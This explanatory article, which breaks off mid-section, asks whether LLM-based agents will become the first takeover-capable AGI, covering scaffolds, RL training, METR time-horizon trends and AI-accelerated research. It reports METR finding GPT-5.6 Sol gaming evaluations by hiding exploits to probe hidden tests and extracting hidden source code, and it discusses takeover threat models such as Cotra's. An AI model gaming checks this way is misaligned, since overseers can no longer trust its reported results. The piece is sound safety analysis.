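# LLM-based agents as a route to takeover-capable AGI, and why some alignment researchers work on other routes

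## What does it mean to call LLM-based agents a route to takeover-capable AGI?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text and that developers then train further to make it useful. An LLM-based agent is a system in which an LLM chooses actions over many steps, supported by tools, memory and other software. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, although authors differ on how capable it must be. Alignment is the field that tries to make the goals and behaviour of AI systems match what their developers, or humanity, intend. Alignment researchers disagree about whether LLM-based agents will be the first AGIs able to take control from humanity.

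In March 2025, Seth Herd asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion site for alignment research, *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?* Herd, who now works on alignment, studied human thought for about 23 years with neural network models of the brain. He thought this route perhaps 60% likely, but he had left EA Global, an effective altruism conference, with the impression that most alignment researchers were not explicitly focused on it. Caleb Biddulph, who was also there, had the opposite impression. Herd could think of two reasons for researchers to focus elsewhere. They might find the route quite possible but expect that aligning the LLM would mostly align the agent, or they might think LLM-based agents unlikely to be the first takeover-capable AGI. The first reason is compatible with Herd's whole forecast. Researchers who expect some other kind of AI to arrive first disagree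 with that forecast, but they can share all his worries about agents and still work on something else.

### From predicting text to acting

An LLM is a neural network that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for each token that could come next. In the first and longest phase of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of existing text through the network and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to lower a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. To produce new text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*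 points out that sceptics are correct about the mechanism when they say LLMs are "just predicting the next token".

Antikythera's *Generality* compares two ways of using a text-predicting network to the fast and slow thinking that psychologists call System 1 and System 2. When the network has to reply immediately, it falls back on learned rules of thumb and is open to trick questions. Given time, the same network can, without further training, write out intermediate results, plans and speculations, which become part of the text it uses to predict what comes next.

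Predicting human text is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to produce what people produced in the same situation. Later training adds reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earned reward. In one kind of RL, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward is based on their preferences. Another kind, which matters more for agents, uses tasks with checkable answers. For example, the model writes many attempts at a programming problem, and a program runs the tests. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can learn a method that no person has used.

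Even after all this training, a model only outputs text. The scaffold is the software that turns the text into action. It feeds the model its context (everything the model reads before it predicts), runs its tools, stores its notes and calls it again. Brown University's *AI I*, course slides from spring 2026, defines agents as language models that can use tools and work indefinitely. One task in the slides, from a systems administration test called TerminalBench 2.0, is to build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) from source code.

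For that task, the scaffold might start by assembling a context with standing instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each, and the task. The model continues the text with a tool call, in this case a command to download and unpack the source code. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the command on an actual machine, appends the output to the context, and calls the model with the longer text. The model then produces a command to generate a default configuration, and the machine prints an error because a program called flex is missing. With the error message in the context, the most likely continuation is a command to install flex, followed by the configuration command again.

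Compilation then prints thousands of lines, too many to keep. The scaffold keeps the last few, and the model writes a short note to a file, recording that the source is unpacked, configuration is finished and compilation has started, along with where the log is stored. If the context fills up, the scaffold can start a new one from the task and the note. The loop stops when the model gives an answer without a tool call, or when the run reaches a limit on time or money. According to the Brown University slides, Anthropic's models Opus 4.6 and Mythos scored 65% and 82% on TerminalBench 2.0, respectively.

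The weights do not change during this run. What the agent learned about that machine is in the context or the notes file, and deleting both returns the agent to where it started. Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience while a system is in use, would require more than this loop. *Language model cognitive architecture*, a LessWrong reference entry that Herd last edited in September 2024, describes the LLM as a "cognitive engine" and the other components as making the system goal-directed and filling gaps in the LLM's abilities. Its best-known example was AutoGPT, an early program of this type. The entry focuses on the gap in episodic memory, the record of particular past events. People with damaged episodic memory can handle only shorter and simpler problems, and the entry rates the memory systems that agents had in 2024 as quite limited.

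### Able to take over, and against humanity's will

A takeover-capable AI is one that could take lasting control from humanity, against humanity's will, if it tried. The term describes an ability, so an AI with entirely benign goals could be takeover-capable, and a hostile one could be much too weak. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, is not takeover-capable because proving theorems gives it no means of acting on anything else. In a reply to Herd, Biddulph judged that AlphaProof would be unlikely to have any desire to take over, since everything it cares about lies within the formal problem. That may well be true, but it is a point about motive, which is easy to confuse with ability.

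The words "against humanity's will" exclude voluntary handovers of control. A commenter named tailcalled asked whether Herd meant to include a future in which people are so impressed by their AI systems that they hand over control as fast as they can, and Herd said he did not. He also doubted that humanity would ever cede control completely, since people could have all the help and advice they wanted and keep the power to change their minds. But he granted that anyone who follows all of an AI's advice has given up control for the time being.

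Tailcalled's answer is the best point in the exchange. People might hand over control believing the arrangement is temporary, then discover that it is permanent because the systems of power have become less and less suited to how humans deal with them. Humanity could lose control this way without any AI seizing it, so no AI would have to be takeover-capable, and the case lies outside Herd's question. An estimate of how likely LLM-based agents are to become takeover-capable therefore doesn't measure this danger, which might come from much weaker systems.

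### Which systems count

Herd uses "language model agent" broadly, to mean any agent that uses models "substantially trained on human language", like the GPT models. The agent may have a lot of scaffolding or very little. It may have separate systems for memory, planning or monitoring its own thinking, and its model may handle images as well as words. Herd thinks these designs share the feature that matters for alignment, which is that an LLM generates the system's "thoughts" while other parts direct and modify them. He contrasts these agents with LLMs that stay relatively passive and work one step at a time at a person's direction, and with AI that relies little on human text.

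Biddulph wondered what a dangerous agent outside this class would look like, and both of his candidates are borderline cases. SIMA is a Google DeepMind agent that acts in video-game worlds. Biddulph describes its training as mostly video, but it has to understand instructions in ordinary language, as would a robot that takes typed commands. Whether that makes it "substantially" trained on language is a matter of degree. AlphaProof, by his account, started from an LLM and so inherited a basic grasp of syntax and logic before it learned to prove theorems. It arguably meets the wording of Herd's definition, but it fits Herd's reason for the definition less well, because its steps are formal proof steps and not thoughts in human language that a person could read for signs of a plan.

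If an AI counts as an LLM-based agent because it got a "warm start" from an LLM, then nearly any AI that companies build in the next few years could count, and the forecast that LLM-based agents come first would be nearly true by definition. After reading the comments, Herd added that his question was perhaps too broad, and that a better one would be what sort of language model agent people expect to reach takeover-capable AGI.

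Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher at Astera who trained as a physicist and focuses on the brain's algorithms, had already made a finer division in April 2023. He sorted the possible algorithms for transformative AI (AI that would radically change the world) into six categories, A to F. Categories A and B are LLMs, and A is the pure case in which scaling up the existing recipe is enough. Category C is much broader and covers systems that resemble or involve LLMs. D covers deep neural networks (networks with many layers) that don't resemble or involve LLMs. E covers neural networks that are not deep in the same sense, which is how Byrnes regards the networks of the human brain. F covers everything else.

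Byrnes thought E the most likely, gave little weight to A, B or C, and gave almost none to F. He also warned against reading too much into the distinction between D and E. He studies what he calls brain-like AGI, which learns as he thinks the brain does, by reinforcement learning and by planning with a learned model of the world. Such an AGI could fall under C, D or E, and he expects the safety problem to be much the same in each case.

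Herd's class covers A, B and a large part of C. Someone who says LLMs will never reach takeover-capable AGI may mean only that scaling up today's models won't be enough, which rules out A but doesn't contradict Herd's forecast. To contradict Herd, one has to reject most of C too, as Byrnes does. An early reply to Byrnes distinguished further possibilities. A bigger version of the current network might fail, while the same network with other kinds of data or another training objective might succeed, as might a language model with a different architecture. The meaning of "LLM" has also broadened since 2023. Byrnes said in 2026 that it now includes RL on checkable tasks, so a present-day sceptic about LLMs doubts that much more of this training, along with more text, would be enough.

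### Three claims in one phrase

Calling LLM-based agents a "route" to takeover-capable AGI may mean that they can reach that level, that they will reach it before any other kind of AI, or that they will build the system that reaches it. People argue for one of these claims and think they have shown another.

Calling LLM-based agents a route to takeover-capable AGI can mean that they can reach that level, or that they will reach it before any other approach does. The second claim implies the first, but the first could be true without the second. For example, LLM-based agents might need forty years while another approach needs ten, and then the fact that they can get there would be of little practical interest. Whether they get there first depends as much on the other approaches as on the agents. In 2023, Byrnes allowed that there may be several workable paths. His position required only that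 LLMs improve slowly enough for another path to arrive before them.

The claim that they will build the system is independent of both. In reply to Herd, Vladimir Nesov suggested that agents able to use tools reliably might sustain a cycle of AI improving AI by doing engineering with established methods, even though they could not produce important new ideas. The cycle might eventually supply the missing abilities without human input. But Nesov also said that without those abilities, the agents' speed advantage might not matter, and human-led research, limited mainly by the supply and cost of computing power, would still be faster. Herd regarded this as a somewhat separate question from his own.

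It also raises the question of when a successor stops being an LLM. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would need. A new paradigm here means a learning algorithm different enough that current trends and safety findings may not carry over. The post's list of landmarks behind today's models includes the transformer (the network design that LLMs use) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and long written-out reasoning in 2024. People still called the result an LLM after each of the last two. If LLM-based agents found one more improvement of that size and the improved system could take over, that system would itself be an LLM-based agent. If they found something that shared only neural networks with earlier models, Herd's forecast would be wrong, even though LLM-based agents would have produced the new system. Byrnes,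 who expects people to do most of the inventing, thinks it makes little difference to technical alignment who invents the next paradigm, since somebody has to align the new system either way. It makes more difference to how soon they have to do it.

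## How could LLM-based agents become generally capable?

An LLM that answers one question at a time is far from able to do most of the intellectual work people do. Those who expect LLM-based agents to become capable of this point to better software around the model, reinforcement learning on longer and more varied tasks, and measurements of ability that have risen steeply for years. These arguments support one another, but they share the weakness that most of the successful training, and most of the measurement, uses tasks with answers that a program can check.

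### Adding what a bare model lacks

In 2023, soon after AutoGPT appeared, Herd compared a bare LLM to a person with excellent automatic language skills but no goals, no memory for events, no senses and no executive function. Psychologists use "executive function" to mean the ways the brain directs its own thinking, such as keeping a goal in view, noticing that an approach has failed, or stopping to think before an important choice. In an ordinary chat, the user does all of this for the model by having the goal, writing a prompt, deciding whether the answer is good enough, and trying another prompt if it isn't.

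AutoGPT used a script to prompt an LLM through the steps of a task. A person typed in a goal, and the script prompted the LLM to split it into subgoals and propose an action for the first. After the action, the script called the LLM again to judge whether the subgoal was complete, then either retried or moved on. The script also saved text from earlier steps, searched it for passages close in meaning to the current situation, and added the best matches to the LLM's context.

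Herd's central claim was that these parts work better together than separately. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. A memory search on the whole episode might return anything to do with shopping. If another call to the LLM first identifies what went wrong, the search can be more specific. It can return earlier orders from similar websites if the problem was the order form, or cases where a shop listed something under another name if the agent couldn't find the product. Memory also helps deliberation. Someone deciding whether to cross a rickety bridge may imagine several outcomes and recall several past decisions, which is more than a person can hold in mind at once. An agent can store each estimate and return to it later, and the stored steps behind the option it picks can serve as its plan. Herd also expected progress to be cheap, since people who can't afford to train an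 LLM can still write better software around one.

The first programs did not work well. People who tried AutoGPT and the similar BabyAGI found that the programs wandered off course even on simple jobs, such as writing blog posts from a list. One user realised how much their own hints and corrections had helped the LLM in ordinary chats. The difficulty is general, because a script relies on the same LLM to judge whether a subgoal is complete. If the LLM has poor judgement, the agent will have poor executive function. Herd acknowledged that his proposed improvements might be harder to make than they looked, and that growth in the models themselves might overtake the approach.

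Developers have built most of the parts on Herd's list, but they moved several of them out of the script and into the model. Models are now trained to write out long reasoning before they act, without a script prompting them. Training also lets them do much of the splitting of goals and checking of results themselves. Tools and image input are standard. Memory has stayed closest to the 2023 picture of written notes, though the software now also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version. Continual learning is still the obvious gap.

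*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) shows how much these memory arrangements matter. ARC Prize is a non-profit that tests how efficiently AI systems learn new things. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra through two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction for longer conversations.

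| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands) | Cost, Adapter (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50 | $23 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38 | $21 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48 | $19 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41 | $19 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37 | $18 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26 | $17 |

The same model got the best score under both harnesses, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The technology site TNW noted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On games solved under both harnesses at the same effort setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster. A likely explanation is that under the Standard harness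 the model has to work out again whatever it didn't write down.

This is good evidence for Herd's view of memory, although ARC Prize switched on the preserved reasoning and the compaction together, so it is unclear from the scores which of them was responsible. Herd liked memory in plain English partly because people could read it, but ARC Prize cannot see the preserved reasoning that accompanied the near-perfect score.

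The harness also made less difference than headlines suggested. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but TNW points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the better model accounts for more than half of the gap, and the adapter's better memory accounts for the rest.

In a third setup, which let Astra run its own code, the model wrote some of the missing parts itself. For a maze game with guards, it started with a navigation program, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. Herd had imagined that people would write such additions. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

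### Training one model on many tasks

The second argument is about where a model's abilities come from, since the software around a model can only organise abilities that the model has. Its best-known early statement is *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Cotra imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research at an ordinary computer. Alex receives an image of the screen and outputs keystrokes.

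Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data. It then trains Alex to imitate what a person would do after seeing the same things on the screen, so that Alex uses a computer roughly as a human would. The last stage is reinforcement learning. Alex works through episodes, each a long string of observations and actions, and training pushes it to maximise its expected total reward over the episode, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The tasks include solving maths puzzles, playing strategy games, writing software, answering factual questions and giving business advice. For software, the reward might depend on how fast the code runs, whether it has bugs, and whether experienced reviewers like its style. Cotra calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks" because human judgements are essential to the rewards, even where evaluators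 decide to rely on an automatic score.

She expects this to produce general ability because of what is easiest for a network to learn. A network that only has to be fairly good at predicting text can rely on crude statistics of language. One that has to be excellent at predicting a single narrow kind, such as wedding announcements from one newspaper, can memorise examples. Neither method is enough for a network that has to be excellent at predicting a great many kinds of text. It does better by learning how physical objects behave, how causes lead to effects and what people tend to want, and it can use that knowledge in situations that never came up in training. Training on difficult tasks from many fields then favours learning general planning and problem-solving skills for the same reason.

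Cotra's essay assumes that enough of this training would yield a model able to do frontier research by itself. She calls this assumption, one of three in the essay, "HFDT scales far". She thought it plausible but chose not to defend it there. Her own best guess was a slower course, with more specialised models and most of the learning happening on the job over many years. Her purpose was to argue that a model trained this way would probably try to seize control, and that argument starts from a powerful model.

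Cotra's description of the training method remains largely accurate. Developers train agents by prediction, then imitation, then reinforcement learning, and these techniques were already in use when she wrote. She expected the change to come from harder and more varied tasks at a larger scale, and put less weight on the source of the reward. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check solutions automatically.

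This training matters so much for agents because errors accumulate. METR observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes n steps with probability p^n. It then finishes a hundred-step task 37% of the time at 99% per step, and 90% of the time at 99.9% per step. An improvement that would hardly be visible on single questions can therefore more than double the success rate on a long task. Real agents can also find and fix their mistakes, and reinforcement learning encourages this because it rewards an attempt if the final result passes the check.

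However, training rewards whatever passes the check. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR (2026) describes one task in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and another in which it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR adds that prompts and scaffolds also affect how often models cheat, so training may not be the only cause. Still, a model that has learned to pass the check may not have learned to do the task, and longer tasks offer more ways to pass without doing the work.

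Much valuable work has no good checker. Someone who picks a new research direction may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice, and then has only one result to learn from. In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tried to measure how well models do this kind of work. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises inflated claims about AI, told reporters that he was not surprised, according to Newsroom America.

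Cotra's scheme addresses this by having people judge the results. For business advice, she suggested a reward that combined how promising the ideas sounded with how well things went when people acted on them. Judgments of how promising ideas sound are quick to collect, but they reward ideas for sounding good. Real outcomes are what developers want to reward, but data on them arrives slowly and in small amounts. Whether skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other tasks may therefore matter more than whether developers can find a reward for every task. Cotra's argument about diverse tasks implies that skills should transfer to some extent, and METR's results suggest that so far they have done so unevenly.

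### The time-horizon trend

The third argument is measured progress, and most versions of it rely on one chart. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in the paper behind METR's announcement, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for eight hours.

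METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

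P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^k),

where T is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of T at which the same curve gives 0.8.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a suite of 228 tasks, gives the first version of GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The horizon is 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). After METR corrected a fitting error in March 2026, its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) was almost exactly 12 hours.

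Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only 1 hour and 10 minutes. If the risk of failure were constant at each step, as in the p^n calculation, its 80% horizon should be nearly 4 hours. The actual curve is much flatter, with the odds of success dropping by only about a third each time the task length doubles, so the agent fails on some quite short tasks and succeeds on some very long ones. METR reports the same pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success depends heavily on the particular task, and length is only a rough guide to difficulty.

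Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If the horizon is H0 at the start and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d).

Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log2(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings. The date depends on the doubling time d, which METR found to be 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Press accounts commonly give about four months. The table below shows the dates the formula gives when counting from early February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. The last column starts from the 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes, which needs about 7.2 doublings to reach 167 hours.

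| Doubling time | One working month at 50% success | One working month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | December 2029 |

These dates illustrate what the formula implies and are not a forecast. They span almost three years, although they all come from the same measurements of the same model. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

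The formula also gives no reason why growth should continue. The faster growth since 2024 coincides with a large shift of computing power into reinforcement learning. That shift can't continue indefinitely, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget, the computing power used for it can grow only as fast as the budget does. But growth could speed up if AI systems begin to do much of the research.

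By 2026 the suite also had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, there are too few failures to fit the curve. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating makes long horizons even harder to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated such runs that it was of little use.

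With its November update, METR tried to raise the ceiling by using much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. As a rough check on the table, a four-month doubling time starting from 12 hours in February reaches 40 hours at the start of September 2026, when Astra came out. The 89-day rate would have reached 40 hours in July, and the 196-day rate would not reach it until January 2027. The evidence is too weak to give the close match much weight, since the suite has changed and "about a week" is a second-hand figure, but the slowest rate now looks too slow for tasks of this kind.

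METR measured this trend on self-contained tasks with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and someone familiar with the code might need far less time. When METR scored agents' work as a whole, instead of only running the tests, performance dropped substantially. Horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, but from very different levels. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how freely people extrapolate from the chart to the replacement of knowledge workers in general, and notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. It may well be both the best available and a measure of the work that reinforcement learning suits best. The trend therefore supports the training argument less than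 it seems to, because both rely on the same sort of task.

### Are agents already speeding up AI research?

If agents speed up AI research, every other ability may arrive sooner, including those that today's agents lack. AI companies have the best data on this speedup, but they have an obvious interest in how that data looks.

Anthropic's index of research automation, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, and Anthropic's published estimates of that speedup stayed below a doubling. Its documentation for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026),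 and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

From August to October 2026, a small outside team from METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's figure is higher than the company's 1.7 because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

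METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help, instead of doubling. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

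Mowshowitz notes that the result surprised METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result also bears on Anthropic's safety commitments, which include an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' report, Cotra thought that a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed by then.

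The factor of two is uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions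 made METR's work harder to check.

Employees gave a far larger number. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, and it had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and its framing, in METR's review of the company's February risk report (2026). But even if the employees were right, a company could still speed up by much less than 12 times. Thomas Kwa, giving his own opinion and not METR's, argues that where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to what faster coding can add. Suppose coding takes up a share c of the time and becomes s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole then becomes

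1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

times faster. If coding was half the work and is now 12 times faster, the result is 1.85, and infinitely fast coding would give 2. Teams can get round part of this by changing how they work, for example by running many cheap experiments where they used to think hard about one. The formula nevertheless shows how an impressive gain for one person and a modest gain for the company can both be real.

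Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks benchmarks overstate even what agents can do now. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, compares benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI at work. That work is messier, and the tasks that agents complete in it are much shorter. He finds that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or the forecasts built on it would predict, so the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He blames a selection effect, because researchers can automatically score only tasks with a clear right answer, and benchmarks fill up with those tasks.

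Naam's comparison is valuable because it uses work that someone needed done. However, it covers only a few months. Staff may also hand over harder tasks as they come to trust their agents, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the agents improved. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed or as good. His findings are compatible with METR's, since an agent can double the pace of progress on checkable tasks and still be unreliable in ordinary research, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to try and whether a result means anything.

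METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion. In McCandlish's account of the findings, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but the pace of progress could still rise. By Kwa's reasoning, how far it rises depends on the share of the work that agents still can't do. That share shrinks and the limit rises if agents learn to choose good experiments as well as they run them, but while their judgement lags, each further gain in coding speed adds less than the one before.

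## What might LLM-based agents remain unable to do?

Agents write code better than they judge what is worth doing. Further training may close this gap, as it did many earlier ones, or the gap may come from something about LLMs that more of the same training won't change. Sceptics have proposed several limits of this second kind. The amount of evidence for them varies a good deal, and for some of them nobody has said what result would refute them.

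### Copying what people did

Steven Byrnes thinks LLMs get most of their power from copying people. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he contrasted imitation learning, where a network does Y in situation X because people did, with reinforcement learning and planning, where an algorithm chooses Y because Y tends to produce some result. He thinks human competence comes mainly from reinforcement learning and planning, and that even human imitation works differently from an LLM's. A child copying a word has to find the mouth and larynx movements that produce the sound, whereas an LLM's prediction of the next token directly becomes its output.

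If he is right, LLMs should do well in situations that resemble their training data, and worse as the resemblance fades. His idea of resemblance is broad enough to include Olympiad mathematics problems, even though these are supposed to be original. People have published tens of thousands of them with solutions, and there are only so many techniques for solving them. An LLM trained on these can try twenty approaches to a new problem until one works.

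In his 2023 essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes called this view "LLM plateau-ism". He withdrew the word "plateau" in a note added to the top of the essay in June 2026. Chess engines haven't reached a plateau either, he points out, since Stockfish 18 (2026) easily beats Stockfish 17 (2024), which easily beats Stockfish 16 (2023), but no chess engine is going to take over the world. On a test with equal numbers of chess puzzles and sports trivia questions, engines would stay at 50% however much they improved at chess. He writes that he should have said LLMs may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others, and that those others are important enough to stop LLMs from ever transforming the world.

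The comparison is fair, but it makes the view much harder to refute. A plateau would have shown up in METR's measurements, and none did. The revised claim is compatible with a rise in any benchmark, as long as the benchmark leaves out something important. It can be tested only if its defenders say in advance which abilities are like the sports trivia. Byrnes told Shapira that he had never had a firm opinion on how far LLMs would get, but that if forced to guess, he would have been surprised by their present abilities.

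As one example, Byrnes guesses that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language with a strange design and put none of it online, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would be worse at using it than he would. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about LLMs, is more optimistic about new languages, because most are so similar to existing ones that the differences, with examples, fit into a few thousand tokens, and an agent that can run the compiler can correct its own mistakes. The two predictions are compatible, because Willison had ordinary languages in mind. A contest between a model and the inventor of a really odd language would be easy to arrange, and if the model matched the inventor after reading the manual, that would be good evidence against Byrnes's view.

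One objection to the imitation argument is that developers also use reinforcement learning, which can teach a model methods that no person has used. Byrnes regards this as a small addition to imitation. He also warns against generalising from LLMs' coding ability, because AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and practice environments and have worked especially hard on code. The spending fits his theory, but it is weak evidence, because it would also make sense if data were just the cheapest way to improve a system that could have learned from less.

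ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because players have to discover the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is hard to explain if the model only does what people did in similar situations. Byrnes could answer that mazes and guards appear in thousands of other games, and that he doesn't count a new arrangement of familiar parts as novelty.

Sceptics who made more specific claims have a poor record. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, published in June 2024 by the LessWrong writer eggsyntax, collected evidence that LLMs might be unable to reason step by step in unfamiliar situations. LLMs did badly at planning how to rearrange coloured blocks. Their scores fell almost to zero when researchers disguised the puzzle by changing its vocabulary, which suggested that the LLMs had been matching familiar text. They also did badly at scheduling meetings and at the original ARC-AGI,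 a set of visual puzzles. François Chollet, who was offering a prize for beating ARC-AGI, argued that LLMs could not solve novel problems however large they became.

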